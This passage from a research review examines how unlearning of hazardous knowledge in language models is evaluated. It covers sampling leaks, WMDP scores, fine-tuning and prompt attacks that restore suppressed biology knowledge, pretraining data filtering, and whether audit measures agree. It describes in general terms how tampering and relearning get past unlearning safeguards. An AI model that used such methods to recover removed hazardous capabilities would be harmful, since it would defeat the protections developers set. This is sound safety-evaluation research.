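Reisizadeh and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The retain model, which was never trained on the invented authors, still gives an answer that counts as correct on 62% of the questions within 128 attempts. Many TOFU questions have answers that a model can guess, such as a genre or a parent's occupation. BLUR-NPO leaks less than the retain model at every number of attempts, so its rising curve is not evidence of retained knowledge.

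Even after comparison with the retain model, repeated sampling finds knowledge in the NPO model that a single answer misses, but less than the raw scores suggest. The NPO model keeps 31% of the original model's advantage over the retain model with one answer and 47% with 128 answers.

RULE's near-zero score is also hard to interpret. An ignorant model would guess the right answer fairly often, so a model that avoids it 128 times in a row may be using knowledge of what to avoid. On a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives the wrong answer reveals the right one. The model may instead recognise the forgotten authors and give vague replies, which would reveal only that someone had wanted them forgotten.

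On MUSE, the score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply. For questions on news articles, NPO's leak rose from 0.23 with one answer to 0.94 with 128, and the original model's rose from 0.38 to 0.97. The table of these scores doesn't include a retain model, but one of the paper's examples suggests that guessing matters here as well. When asked which number replaced 666 on a bus route to Hel in Poland, the retain model also produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 attempts.

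Sampling settings make a large difference to how much a model leaks. Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and top-p limits the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. On TOFU, raising the temperature with top-p at 0.2 hardly increased the leak, whereas raising top-p increased it even at a low temperature. This makes sense because when p is 0.2, a most likely token with a probability of 20% or more fills the whole set, leaving no alternatives to sample. A developer who controls these settings can therefore limit such leaks, but anyone with the weights can change the settings.

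The WMDP results are the hardest to interpret. RMU's leak on the biology questions rose with the number of attempts, but random guessing among the four options would include the right one in 90% of sets of eight answers. NPO's leak stayed at 26% however many answers the researchers drew, which is what a model that always gives the same letter would score. The researchers then removed the options and had a language model grade the written answers from 1 to 3. RMU again leaked more with more attempts under high-randomness sampling. However, the middle grade goes to any relevant knowledge, even if it doesn't support the correct answer, so an answer containing only harmless general biology could receive it. NPO leaked nothing because it wrote gibberish, so this result can't show whether its weights still contain the knowledge. The paper nevertheless takes the result as a sign that NPO removes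 it.

Leak@k gives the adversary an advantage that usable information does not, because the grader already knows the right answer and picks out the best attempt. A right answer with a probability of 1% has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts, but the adversary still has to find it among the wrong ones. The log loss on that answer is 6.6 bits. Leak@k suits an adversary who can check candidates quickly, as with a password, better than one who would need a laboratory experiment for each.

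### What WMDP stands for

Recent papers describe the same WMDP score differently. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) presents it as reflecting whether the model has truly forgotten, EvoMU as measuring the suppression of a capability, and ICCU as measuring whether a model can be kept from disclosing dangerous information. ICCU's description is the most accurate because the score depends only on the model's outputs.

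Knowing a fact also differs from being able to use it in a task. The biology questions test knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that these questions do not directly evaluate dangerous capabilities, which may also require interpreting images and using tools. Li and colleagues included cybersecurity questions that require reasoning about program code and interpreting network data, so a lower cybersecurity score could mean that the model has lost skills as well as facts.

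Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. The first claim holds for models in general, because a model that knows the answers normally gives them, but not for a model trained to stop giving them. The matching scores on the 122 withheld questions can't show what a model retains or what a person could do with it, because those questions are also multiple-choice.

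A randomised trial supports the second half of the claim. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading language models of the time, without the usual safety filters.

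Of the participants with the models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Too few people finished to rule out a substantial effect. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of those with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for the hardest step, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

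The result applies to models from mid-2025 and to hands-on work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that, on tasks done at a computer, novices with language models did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. How useful a model's knowledge is to an attacker thus depends on which steps the attacker can't already do.

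Unlearning removes at most the model's contribution to those steps, and a WMDP score doesn't measure how large that contribution is. The same limit applies to every probe, patch and fine-tuning test that uses WMDP answers as its target. These tests can recover more of the answers than a benchmark does, but a bit of information about an answer brings an adversary no closer to a working weapon when it comes from the activations than when it comes from the model's output.

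## What fine-tuning brings back, and what it teaches

Unlike a benchmark, which leaves the model unchanged, a fine-tuning test trains an unlearned model a little further and measures how much of the lost performance returns. A model that answers correctly afterwards may have learned the answers during the test.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger's split, described earlier, is meant to tell these two cases apart. They made a model unlearn five groups of 157 facts each, trained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth, whose facts were independent of the others. Unlearning had affected all five groups, so training on four could undo a general tendency to withhold the answers.

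They used four sets of facts. The first is twentieth-century events and the years in which they happened. The second comes from MMLU, a broad general-knowledge exam, whose subjects they sorted into ten categories with little in common. The third is a version of WMDP without questions that overlap or test skills. The fourth is random birth years for invented people, which the model had to learn by fine-tuning before it could unlearn them. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

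Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after training divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. On the three sets the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method. On the set of historical years, training restored accuracy even when they made RMU so strong that the model's accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%.

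A ratio of accuracies makes the recovery look somewhat more complete than it is, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scores 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model gets back to about 70%. By the earlier conversion, that is 0.65 bits per question, compared with 0.96 for the original. The unlearned model would have recovered about two thirds of the information, which is still far too much for a method meant to remove it.

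On the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but this time gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. Guessing would give a similar rate, 28% if the original model gets 90% of the birthdays right. Deeb and Roger also took a model that had never seen the birthdays, trained it on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth, where its best score was 31.2%. They report the highest score across several training runs, which pushes even a guessing model above 25%, so the facts were close to independent.

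This result is the reason to suspect that tests on facts taught by fine-tuning, such as TOFU's, overstate how well an unlearning method works. Deeb and Roger are cautious about this because they tested only one set of such facts.

They also checked that their test works when the knowledge is certain to be present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they froze those layers and trained the upper half to withhold some people's birthdays but not others'. The model scored 35% on the birthdays it was trained to withhold and 82% on the rest. After they retrained it on some of the withheld birthdays, it scored 83% on the other withheld birthdays. So the low recovery rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers probably don't mean that the test cannot recover birthdays at all.

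Deeb and Roger expect the test to miss hidden facts if a method hides each one in a separate part of the model, because undoing one change would then leave the others in place.

### Eight unlearning methods under attack

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared more methods and more attacks, using 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had unlearned the WMDP biology material. They made these versions with eight unlearning methods and, for most methods, took versions from eight stages of training. They ran 11 attacks on each version, of which five searched for prompts and six tampered with the model's activations or weights.

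The table shows the best version of five of the methods. Representation rerouting trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text no longer resemble the original ones. Tampering attack resistance (TAR) trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Fluency is scored from 0 to 1 on a test of written answers. The bits column uses the earlier conversion.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Bits after tampering | Fluency |
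|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The other three methods ended at 64% or 65%. Representation rerouting withstood prompts almost perfectly and then regained nearly all its accuracy under tampering. No fine-tuning attack took more than 16 steps, and for six of the eight methods one step raised accuracy by over 25 percentage points.

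RMU's 57% does not prove that RMU removed part of the knowledge. In the small single-author project described earlier, an RMU version of Llama-3-8B reached 69.5% after training on school arithmetic.

TAR has the lowest score after tampering, at 36%, but its fluency is so poor that the model is of little use. Che and colleagues therefore call its robustness unremarkable. Damage this general may keep a model from recovering anything, including hazardous knowledge.

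Some of the attacks trained on biology papers from the forget set, which may contain answers to the test questions, so these scores could include some new learning. This effect is probably small, because each attack used at most 128 examples. The filtered models described below, which had never been trained on such papers, learned from them far more slowly.

### Recovery from data without the answers

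An attack is more informative when its training data cannot contain the answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, called this kind of attack benign relearning. On TOFU, they made a small model forget ten invented authors, then trained it further on material about those authors that never mentioned one of each author's books. They checked whether the model could again name the missing book. In a second experiment, they made a model forget the Harry Potter books, then trained it further on text that left out every sentence containing the name Hermione Granger.

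After light unlearning, fine-tuning brought back the missing title or name in over 70% of cases. Longer unlearning made recovery harder. Recovering an invented book title is much better evidence of remaining knowledge than a correct multiple-choice answer, because a model has practically no chance of guessing the title.

Researchers disagree about which fine-tuning data best restore forgotten knowledge. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark with relearning data at several levels of relevance, found that models recovered more when the data overlapped more with the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, point out that its datasets differ in size, so the models trained on more relevant data also received more training steps. With equal numbers of steps, most of the difference disappeared. When the forgotten material was Harry Potter, Latin filler text worked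 about as well as passages about the books.

The filler result is weaker than it looks. Yoon and colleagues measured how many words the model's answers shared with the original model's, and used the highest value reached during training. A model that goes from gibberish to fluent sentences will share more words with the original whether or not it recovers any facts.

Their experiment on TOFU is stronger because it counts only exact matches. The model had to give a forgotten author's full name from a description. One training set contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions that asked for the full names of different authors from descriptions. Training on the questions about different authors restored far more of the forgotten names under all three unlearning methods. At one stage of gradient ascent, training on questions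 about the forgotten authors restored none of the names, while training on questions about other authors restored them after a few steps.

This result bears on whether the test teaches the model the answers. The questions about the forgotten authors could have taught it, because they often contain the authors' names. The questions about different authors contain none of those names, yet they brought back more because of their form. Yoon and colleagues conclude that unlearning had tied the suppression to the form of the question, and they found that paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning made recovery harder.

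*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests how unrelated data can have this effect. It studies very small networks that compute simple logical clauses, so researchers can read from the weights which clause each part encodes. After erasing one clause, they trained the network on unrelated clauses, which almost entirely reversed the change that erasure had made to the weights. The clauses share features, so repairing those features for the remaining clauses also repairs them for the erased one.

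Large models may behave similarly. Song and colleagues found that an internal measurement taken before an attack helped predict which unlearned models would recover, but not which facts would return. We would expect this result if unlearning blocks a route that many facts share, but the result doesn't prove that it does.

### When the test teaches the answers

Feng and colleagues object that many fine-tuning tests assume, without checking, that the training facts are independent of the test facts. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 authors and trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it started with no knowledge of these authors, but its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly. If an unlearned model had shown the same rise, a researcher might have mistaken it for recovered knowledge.

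The experiment shows a problem but not its source. Feng and colleagues write that each question concerns a different person, yet they wrote ten questions per author. Unless they kept each author's ten questions together, a random choice of 500 training questions would include at least one about roughly 94% of the authors. Even with a split by author, a small model could improve by learning the multiple-choice format or patterns in how the wrong options were written. It could also learn to infer an author's country from their name, and their language from the country.

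Their other objection concerns the format of the data. They unlearned one model with NPO on multiple-choice questions and another with RMU on research papers, then retrained each on both kinds of text from the retain set. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the format matched the one used in unlearning, which agrees with what Yoon and colleagues found on TOFU. An attacker who doesn't know how the developer carried out the unlearning may therefore do worse than the test suggests.

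The scoring method mattered too. Fine-tuning brought the models back to about the original score when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when they compared the probabilities of the written answers, as in the cloze format, especially for NPO. A recovered letter is therefore weaker evidence that a model knows a fact than a recovered statement of the fact. The cloze results don't show that the facts were missing, though, because cloze scores can understate what a model knows.

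### What a prompt can carry

The same worry applies to prompts. Feng and colleagues argue that an optimised string of 100 tokens, which can hold about 1,500 bits, may have supplied the answers it seemed to recover from an unlearned model. The model got about 55% of some 1,300 questions right, and they count 2 bits for each correct answer, which gives 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

This count assigns 2 bits to every right answer, although guessing alone would get a quarter of the questions right. A 1,040-bit message could state the answers to 40% of the questions, and a reader who guessed the rest would reach 55% accuracy. By the earlier conversion, the most efficient code needs only 0.29 bits per question for 55% accuracy. That is about 380 bits for the whole test, which would fit in about 26 tokens.

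The correction makes the string look even more capable of carrying the answers, but capacity is only an upper limit on content. A blank notebook has room for every answer in an exam, but carrying one is no reason to suspect a student of cheating. The relevant question is whether the answers had any way of getting into the string.

To make this precise, let D be the data the attacker uses, θ the unlearned model's weights and Y the answers to the held-out questions. By the chain rule for mutual information, everything the attacker could know about the answers splits into two parts:

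I(θ, D; Y) = I(D; Y) + I(θ; Y | D)

I(D; Y) is the information the attacker's data D provide about the test answers Y, and I(θ; Y | D) is the information the model θ adds for someone who already has the data. A prompt or weight update is computed from θ and D, possibly with some randomness, so by the data processing inequality it cannot contain more information about the answers than the sum of these two terms. If the data are independent of the test answers, I(D; Y) is zero and everything recovered came from the model. This holds for both a 100-token prompt and a change to billions of weights.

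The search for the string used fewer than ten questions, whose answers total less than 20 bits. Those answers can carry information about the other questions only because WMDP questions are not independent. For example, an optimised string might lead the model to favour the longest option. That rule gives 0.15 bits per question without any knowledge of biology, about half of the 0.29 bits at 55% accuracy. It also takes very little space in the prompt, so dependence between the questions is a much better reason for doubt than the length of the string.

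Answers can also get into the string through an optimiser that has seen them, as Feng and colleagues demonstrate. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had overfitted and memorised every answer. They then used this model to optimise a string on seven questions and gave the string to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. This is a gain of about 0.2 bits per question, or 250 bits in all.

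Even so, the result doesn't establish that the string carried answers. The search was rewarded only for success on seven questions, so it didn't select for strings that encoded the answers to more than a thousand others. The string may have helped a small model with the test format, or led it to exploit patterns in the answer options. The experiment lacked a control, which would be a second string optimised in the same way on a model that had never seen the test. If that string also raised accuracy to about 54%, both strings could have worked without carrying any answers.

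Feng and colleagues got the 53.9% accuracy with such a string on an unlearned model by reading the letter probabilities. When the model had to write its answer, it scored 26.3% with the same string. Whatever the string supplied or unlocked, it was of little use to someone who could only read the model's replies.

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and disclose how much information an attack can inject. The number of bits in a prompt measures this poorly, and the equivalent count for fine-tuning would be useless because a weight update can hold billions of bits. Running the same attack on a model that never had the facts gives a better estimate. Deeb and Roger did this with the birthdays. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes the same comparison for knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent a database of facts as vectors. It gives a retrained model and the unlearned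 model the same fine-tuning, then scores the unlearned model against the retrained one.

### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models that allow this kind of comparison for hazardous knowledge. Before pretraining, they removed the roughly 8% of documents that contained at least two of about 6,000 terms related to biological threats.

O'Brien and colleagues excluded 405 WMDP biology questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the two filtered models 34.7% and 33.9%. Random guessing on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the filtered models still did clearly better than chance. By the earlier conversion, their scores correspond to about 0.03 bits per question, compared with 0.11 for the unfiltered model. Some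 of the filtered models' information may come from hazardous text that passed the filter, and some from general biology or subtler patterns in the options.

Filtering might also have lowered scores by removing the exam-style text from which models learn to answer multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained both kinds of model on nearly 100,000 such documents, again without the filtered material. Scores rose by about 2 points for both, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap.

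The most telling comparison between filtering and unlearning used fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models did no better on the biology questions afterward, while a model protected by circuit breaking, the technique behind representation rerouting, rapidly regained its score. Wikipedia articles chosen without regard to biology contain little that would help on the test, so training on them can restore only knowledge already in the weights, and the filtered models had little of it to restore.

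O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on the WMDP forget set, a collection of 24,453 papers on the hazardous topics. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what models with other safeguards had withstood. The papers in the forget set may well contain the answers, so this attack measures how fast a model learns the subject. The filtered models' resistance is also the reason to think that the 128 examples in Che and colleagues' attacks taught very little.

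This kind of resistance is modest in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the harder part to be obtaining good training data, especially since text about real weapons is harder to assemble than text about a harmless proxy.

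A filtered model can also use facts it doesn't know if the prompt supplies them. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer before the question, the filtered models did well. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read a paper and apply it.

### Slow relearning and missing knowledge

Work from 2026 shows that the amount of training a model withstands is not a sound measure of how little it knows, even though filtered models relearn slowly and most unlearned models relearn quickly.

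Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They measured how much medical text each model had to be fine-tuned on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. An RMU model started with a much higher loss than the filtered models, but its loss fell steeply almost at once, while theirs declined gradually. One would expect a sudden drop if fine-tuning removes an obstacle, and a gradual decline if it builds up knowledge.

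The totals show a smaller contrast. At the largest size, the RMU model needed one-thirteenth as much text as a model trained with individual medical tokens hidden, but two-thirds as much as a model trained without the medical documents. This may be partly because a model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its vocabulary and style, without learning many specific facts. A test on held-out facts might separate the models more clearly.

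Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) produced a model that resists training far better than a filtered one. They removed the documents with the most medical content from the training data, and during pretraining they took regular steps of gradient ascent on some of those documents so that the model would assign them low probability. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The RMU models in the table are filtered models to which the researchers later applied RMU.

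| Parameters | Filtered | Filtered, then RMU | Filtered and suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the suppressed model needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning text as the filtered one, but this resistance doesn't show that it knew less medicine. The filtered model never trained on the removed documents, while the suppressed model processed some of them repeatedly. Gradient ascent makes the weights depend on the text, just as ordinary training does, so the suppressed model's weights may contain more information about those documents.

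Part of the gap may also exist because suppression removed some of the medical knowledge that a filtered model still learns from the remaining documents. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the models differ in how much they know or only in how they organise it. All of their models eventually caught up, and even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the largest one processed in pretraining.

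In one of their side experiments, the initial damage was a poor guide to how much text a model needed to catch up. Training algorithms keep running averages of past adjustments, and the researchers compared sharing these averages between pretraining and suppression with keeping them separate. For the smallest model, the loss on medical papers rose to 10.99 above the unfiltered model's with shared averages, compared with 0.47 with separate ones. An evaluator who looked only at the finished models would have judged the one with shared averages to be far more ignorant. But both then needed about 1.6 times as much text as the filtered model to catch up, and nearly all of the extra loss vanished in the first few steps.

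How well a model resists fine-tuning also depends on how hard the attacker tries. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected with representation noising, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning. They searched more widely than usual for training settings that worked, and reached the same accuracy as they did by fine-tuning the original model. After a narrower search, an attacker might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

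Fine-tuning can also teach a model things it never knew, so full recovery does not prove that the knowledge was there all along. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, without any viral proteins. Later training on the removed sequences raised performance to that of an unfiltered model, at a cost of at most about $80. Since the models had not seen these sequences before, nearly all of the gain must have been new learning. In terms of the chain rule, I(D; Y) was large because the attacker's data came from the same protein families as the test.

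A failed attack is hard to interpret without knowing how well the model can still learn. One check is to teach the model newly invented facts, using the same training as in the attack. If it learns those as slowly as it relearns the hazardous ones, the safeguard has slowed learning in general, and the failed attack is little evidence of whether the hazardous facts are still in the weights.

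## Do the measures agree?

Two measures of unlearning can give different scores because they measure different things, or because researchers used them with different models, questions and settings. Applying several measures to the same models removes the second reason. The few studies that do this mostly test whether models that look thoroughly unlearned by one measure also look that way by another.

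### Residual knowledge and successful attacks

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, by Goel and colleagues, relates residual knowledge to the success of two attacks. One fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small set of harmless examples, and the other removes a single direction from its activations. For comparison, the paper also relates the success of these attacks to Min-K%++, a membership test that uses only the model's token probabilities.

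| Models | Fine-tuning, residual knowledge | Fine-tuning, Min-K%++ | Activation edit, residual knowledge | Activation edit, Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Gemma | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Qwen | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Residual knowledge has the stronger relation to attack success in all six comparisons, but it is unclear whether the numbers are correlations, as they are labeled in the caption, or coefficients from a regression that estimates residual knowledge from attack success, as they are described in the text. If they are correlations, residual knowledge shares 36% to 50% of its variation with the success of fine-tuning, and 20% to 31% with the success of activation edits. If they are ordinary regression coefficients, their size depends on the units, so a coefficient for residual knowledge in bits can't be compared with one for a Min-K%++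 score.

The significance marks don't fit plain correlations. For fine-tuning on Llama, the paper marks 0.41 as significant at the 1% level and 0.60 only at the 5% level. When correlations come from the same set of models, the larger one always has the smaller p-value. Swapping the two marks, in case the legend reversed them, produces the same problem for Gemma, where 0.39 would then be more significant than 0.65.

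Goel and colleagues also don't say how many models they used, only that none had more than 7 billion parameters. This rules out the larger Llama and Gemma models behind their main results. Of the models they name, one Llama, one Gemma and one Qwen are within the limit. Five unlearning methods and two benchmarks give ten unlearned models per family. A correlation over ten models must exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, and one of 0.24 would need nearly 70 models. The results suggest that models with more residual knowledge are easier to attack, but they don't reliably show how strong the relation is.

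### How well one attack predicts another

Che and colleagues tested how similar 11 attacks are by comparing their effects on 65 unlearned models. They recorded how much each attack raised each model's WMDP biology score, then used principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that reproduce most of a table of numbers. Three components explained 89% of the variation. The largest separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from the other nine attacks.

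The five prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so an auditor who has run one learns little from running the others. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text and pruning (deleting the least important weights) behaved more like some of the prompt attacks than like fine-tuning on biology.

The 89% figure partly reflects the design of the analysis. Most of the models came from eight stages of the same unlearning runs. A model from an early stage has lost little, so no attack can restore much, and this alone makes the attacks look alike. Che and colleagues reduced this problem by giving less weight to models that had unlearned poorly. But they do not describe putting the attacks on a common scale, so the attacks with the most variable gains count most. On the best RMU model, for example, the most successful prompt attack added 8 points, while the most successful tampering attack added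 31. Three components could therefore explain most of the total variation and still miss much of what distinguishes the prompt attacks.

A developer who keeps a model's weights private can use fine-tuning to estimate what future prompts might achieve. The better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed an attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate, but sometimes the estimate was far too cautious. For example, the best model made with representation rerouting gained 2 points from prompts and 40 from tampering.

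Che and colleagues also tried to predict the worst prompt attack from the results of other attacks, testing each prediction on an unlearning method left out of the fitting. With four attacks as inputs, the predictions scored 0.83 when tampering attacks were included and 0.77 when they were not, where 1 is perfect. Including tampering attacks did not improve predictions of the average prompt attack. All the models derive from one version of Llama 3, so the 65 results are far from independent.

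These predictions also carried over poorly to another test. Scores on the institute's own biology evaluation correlated with WMDP scores at 0.64. Once Che and colleagues accounted for this correlation, most tampering attacks on WMDP were of little use for predicting performance on the institute's evaluation.

A cautious upper estimate can still rank models wrongly. *REBEL* (2026) uses evolutionary search to improve attack prompts. On WMDP, models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO had similar benchmark scores and similar recovery curves under fine-tuning, but the evolved prompts succeeded 60% of the time against NPO and 33% against SimNPO. On TOFU, the standard scores were again similar, but the order reversed, with the prompts succeeding 36% of the time against NPO and 60% against SimNPO. These results are compatible with those of Che and colleagues. If fine-tuning returns nearly every model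 to its original score, it sets an upper limit on the prompt attacks but leaves few differences for ranking the models.

### Internal measurements and recovery

Song and colleagues tested whether an internal measurement can predict recovery. Their audit translates middle-layer activations into words and counts how often part of a forgotten author's name is among the ten most likely tokens even though the model doesn't output it. The more often this happened before the attack, the fewer fine-tuning steps the model needed to recover, with a rank correlation of −0.70. After they controlled for standard scores of forgetting and general usefulness, the partial correlation with recovery was 0.33, so the audit adds some information to those scores, but less than the −0.70 suggests.

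In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) calculated how strongly a small change to each weight would affect the model's loss on hazardous text, and compared this sensitivity before and after unlearning. Across 11 unlearned models, those with larger shifts in sensitivity tended to regain more WMDP accuracy when fine-tuned (rank correlation 0.65).

A smaller change does not imply a safer model. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the 12 methods shifted the sensitivities on hazardous text by less than 0.1%, compared with 7% for RMU, and these three models predicted the text about as well as before. They had little to regain because they had lost little, so the correlation may mostly reflect which methods had any effect.

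*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) measures how fragmented a model's activations are and compares this with the success of four attacks. Among the 26 or 27 runs in which unlearning had verifiably worked, seven of eight fragmentation measures were significantly related to the success of an attack that places material in the prompt. None was significantly related to the success of activation steering, automated prompt search or membership inference. The paper therefore limits its conclusion to the one attack. The same caution applies to any internal measure that researchers have checked against only one kind of adversary.

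### Three audits of TOFU

Three internal audits have scored the same four unlearning methods on TOFU. In every column of the table, a higher number means that more knowledge survived. The first column gives residual knowledge in bits for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The second is one minus the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which Lee and colleagues measured on a Llama model of the same size. The third is the median result of Song and colleagues' audit, on a scale where the retain model is 0 and the original model is 1.

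| Method | Residual knowledge | One minus UDS | Access to the author's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| SimNPO | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

RMU ranks first, second and last across the measures. Even within one audit, its rank depends on how the results are summarized. In Song and colleagues' audit, RMU did worse than SimNPO by the median, but 88% of the SimNPO models had significantly more access than the retain model, compared with 67% of the RMU models.

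Some of this disagreement must come from the models rather than the measures, because developers can apply the same method with very different strengths. Lee and colleagues raised NPO's UDS by 0.199 just by choosing a higher learning rate, which would lower its entry in the table from 0.38 to 0.18, the lowest in the column. When Song and colleagues applied both UDS and their own audit to the same models, the two mostly agreed, with the correlation of −0.72 reported earlier. One paper's ranking of methods is therefore weak evidence against another's unless both tested the same weights.

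### WMDP results on one scale

The next table puts the WMDP biology results for RMU, ELM and SimNPO on a common scale, with bits per question in brackets. The first four rows come from Sharma and Trivedi. The fifth is Doshi and Stickland's result from training the published RMU model on ordinary web text, and the last is from Che and colleagues.

| Measure | Original | RMU | ELM | SimNPO | Base model and questions |
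|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers | 65% (0.51) | 30% (0.01) | 24% (0.00) | 46% (0.15) | Zephyr-7B, all 1,273 |
| Letter probe | 67% (0.56) | 33% (0.02) | 32% (0.02) | 53% (0.26) | Zephyr-7B, from the 1,273 |
| Option probe | 63% (0.46) | 48% (0.18) | 51% (0.22) | 59% (0.37) | Zephyr-7B, from the 1,273 |
| One direction removed | not tested | 49% (0.19) | 39% (0.07) | not tested | Zephyr-7B, 891 held out |
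| Fine-tuning | not tested | 66% (0.53) | not known | not known | Zephyr-7B, no answer counts as wrong |
| Best tampering attack | 71% (0.67) | 57% (0.33) | 71% (0.67) | not known | Llama-3-8B |

The RMU column is the closest available approximation to a curve of recoverable bits against budget. On Zephyr-7B, an adversary who only reads the answers gets almost nothing, one who reads or edits activations gets up to 0.19 bits, and one who trains the model gets about 0.53 bits, roughly as much as the original contained. The bits recovered from activations may include little hazardous knowledge, since always choosing the longest option yields 0.15 bits and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models reach about 0.08. Both baselines are far below the amount recovered by training.

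The measures agree better on the order of the methods here than on TOFU. On Zephyr-7B, SimNPO retains the most information, whether measured by its own answers or by either probe. RMU and ELM are hard to tell apart until the Llama versions are tampered with; ELM then regains all of the bits and RMU about half. This last difference can't be assumed to hold for Zephyr-7B, where RMU recovered fully.

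How large a recovery looks also depends on the unit. Suppose the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one gets back to 61.6%. It has then regained 88% of the original score, 81% of the accuracy above chance, and 67% of the bits. These percentages differ more for weaker recoveries.

| Result | Share of accuracy | Share of accuracy above chance | Share of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61.6% against 70% | 88% | 81% | 67% |
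| RMU on Llama-3-8B, best tampering attack | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| RMU on Zephyr-7B, option probe | 76% | 61% | 38% |
| RMU on Zephyr-7B, letter probe | 49% | 19% | 4% |

On the letter probe, RMU keeps half of the original model's performance or a twenty-fifth of the information, depending on the measure. The share of accuracy is the least useful of the three measures, because it gives a model that knows nothing credit for correct guesses.

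The choice between the other two depends on whether a model is equally confident about every answer, as the conversion assumes. If the RMU version of Llama-3-8B knows 43% of the answers, guesses the rest, and its probabilities show which ones it knows, an observer gains 0.85 bits per question instead of 0.33. If the original model's probabilities are just as revealing, the RMU version has regained 70% of the bits, the same share as it has regained of accuracy above chance. Researchers would have to publish the log loss on each question, as well as the number of right answers, to settle this.

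### The disagreement over RMU

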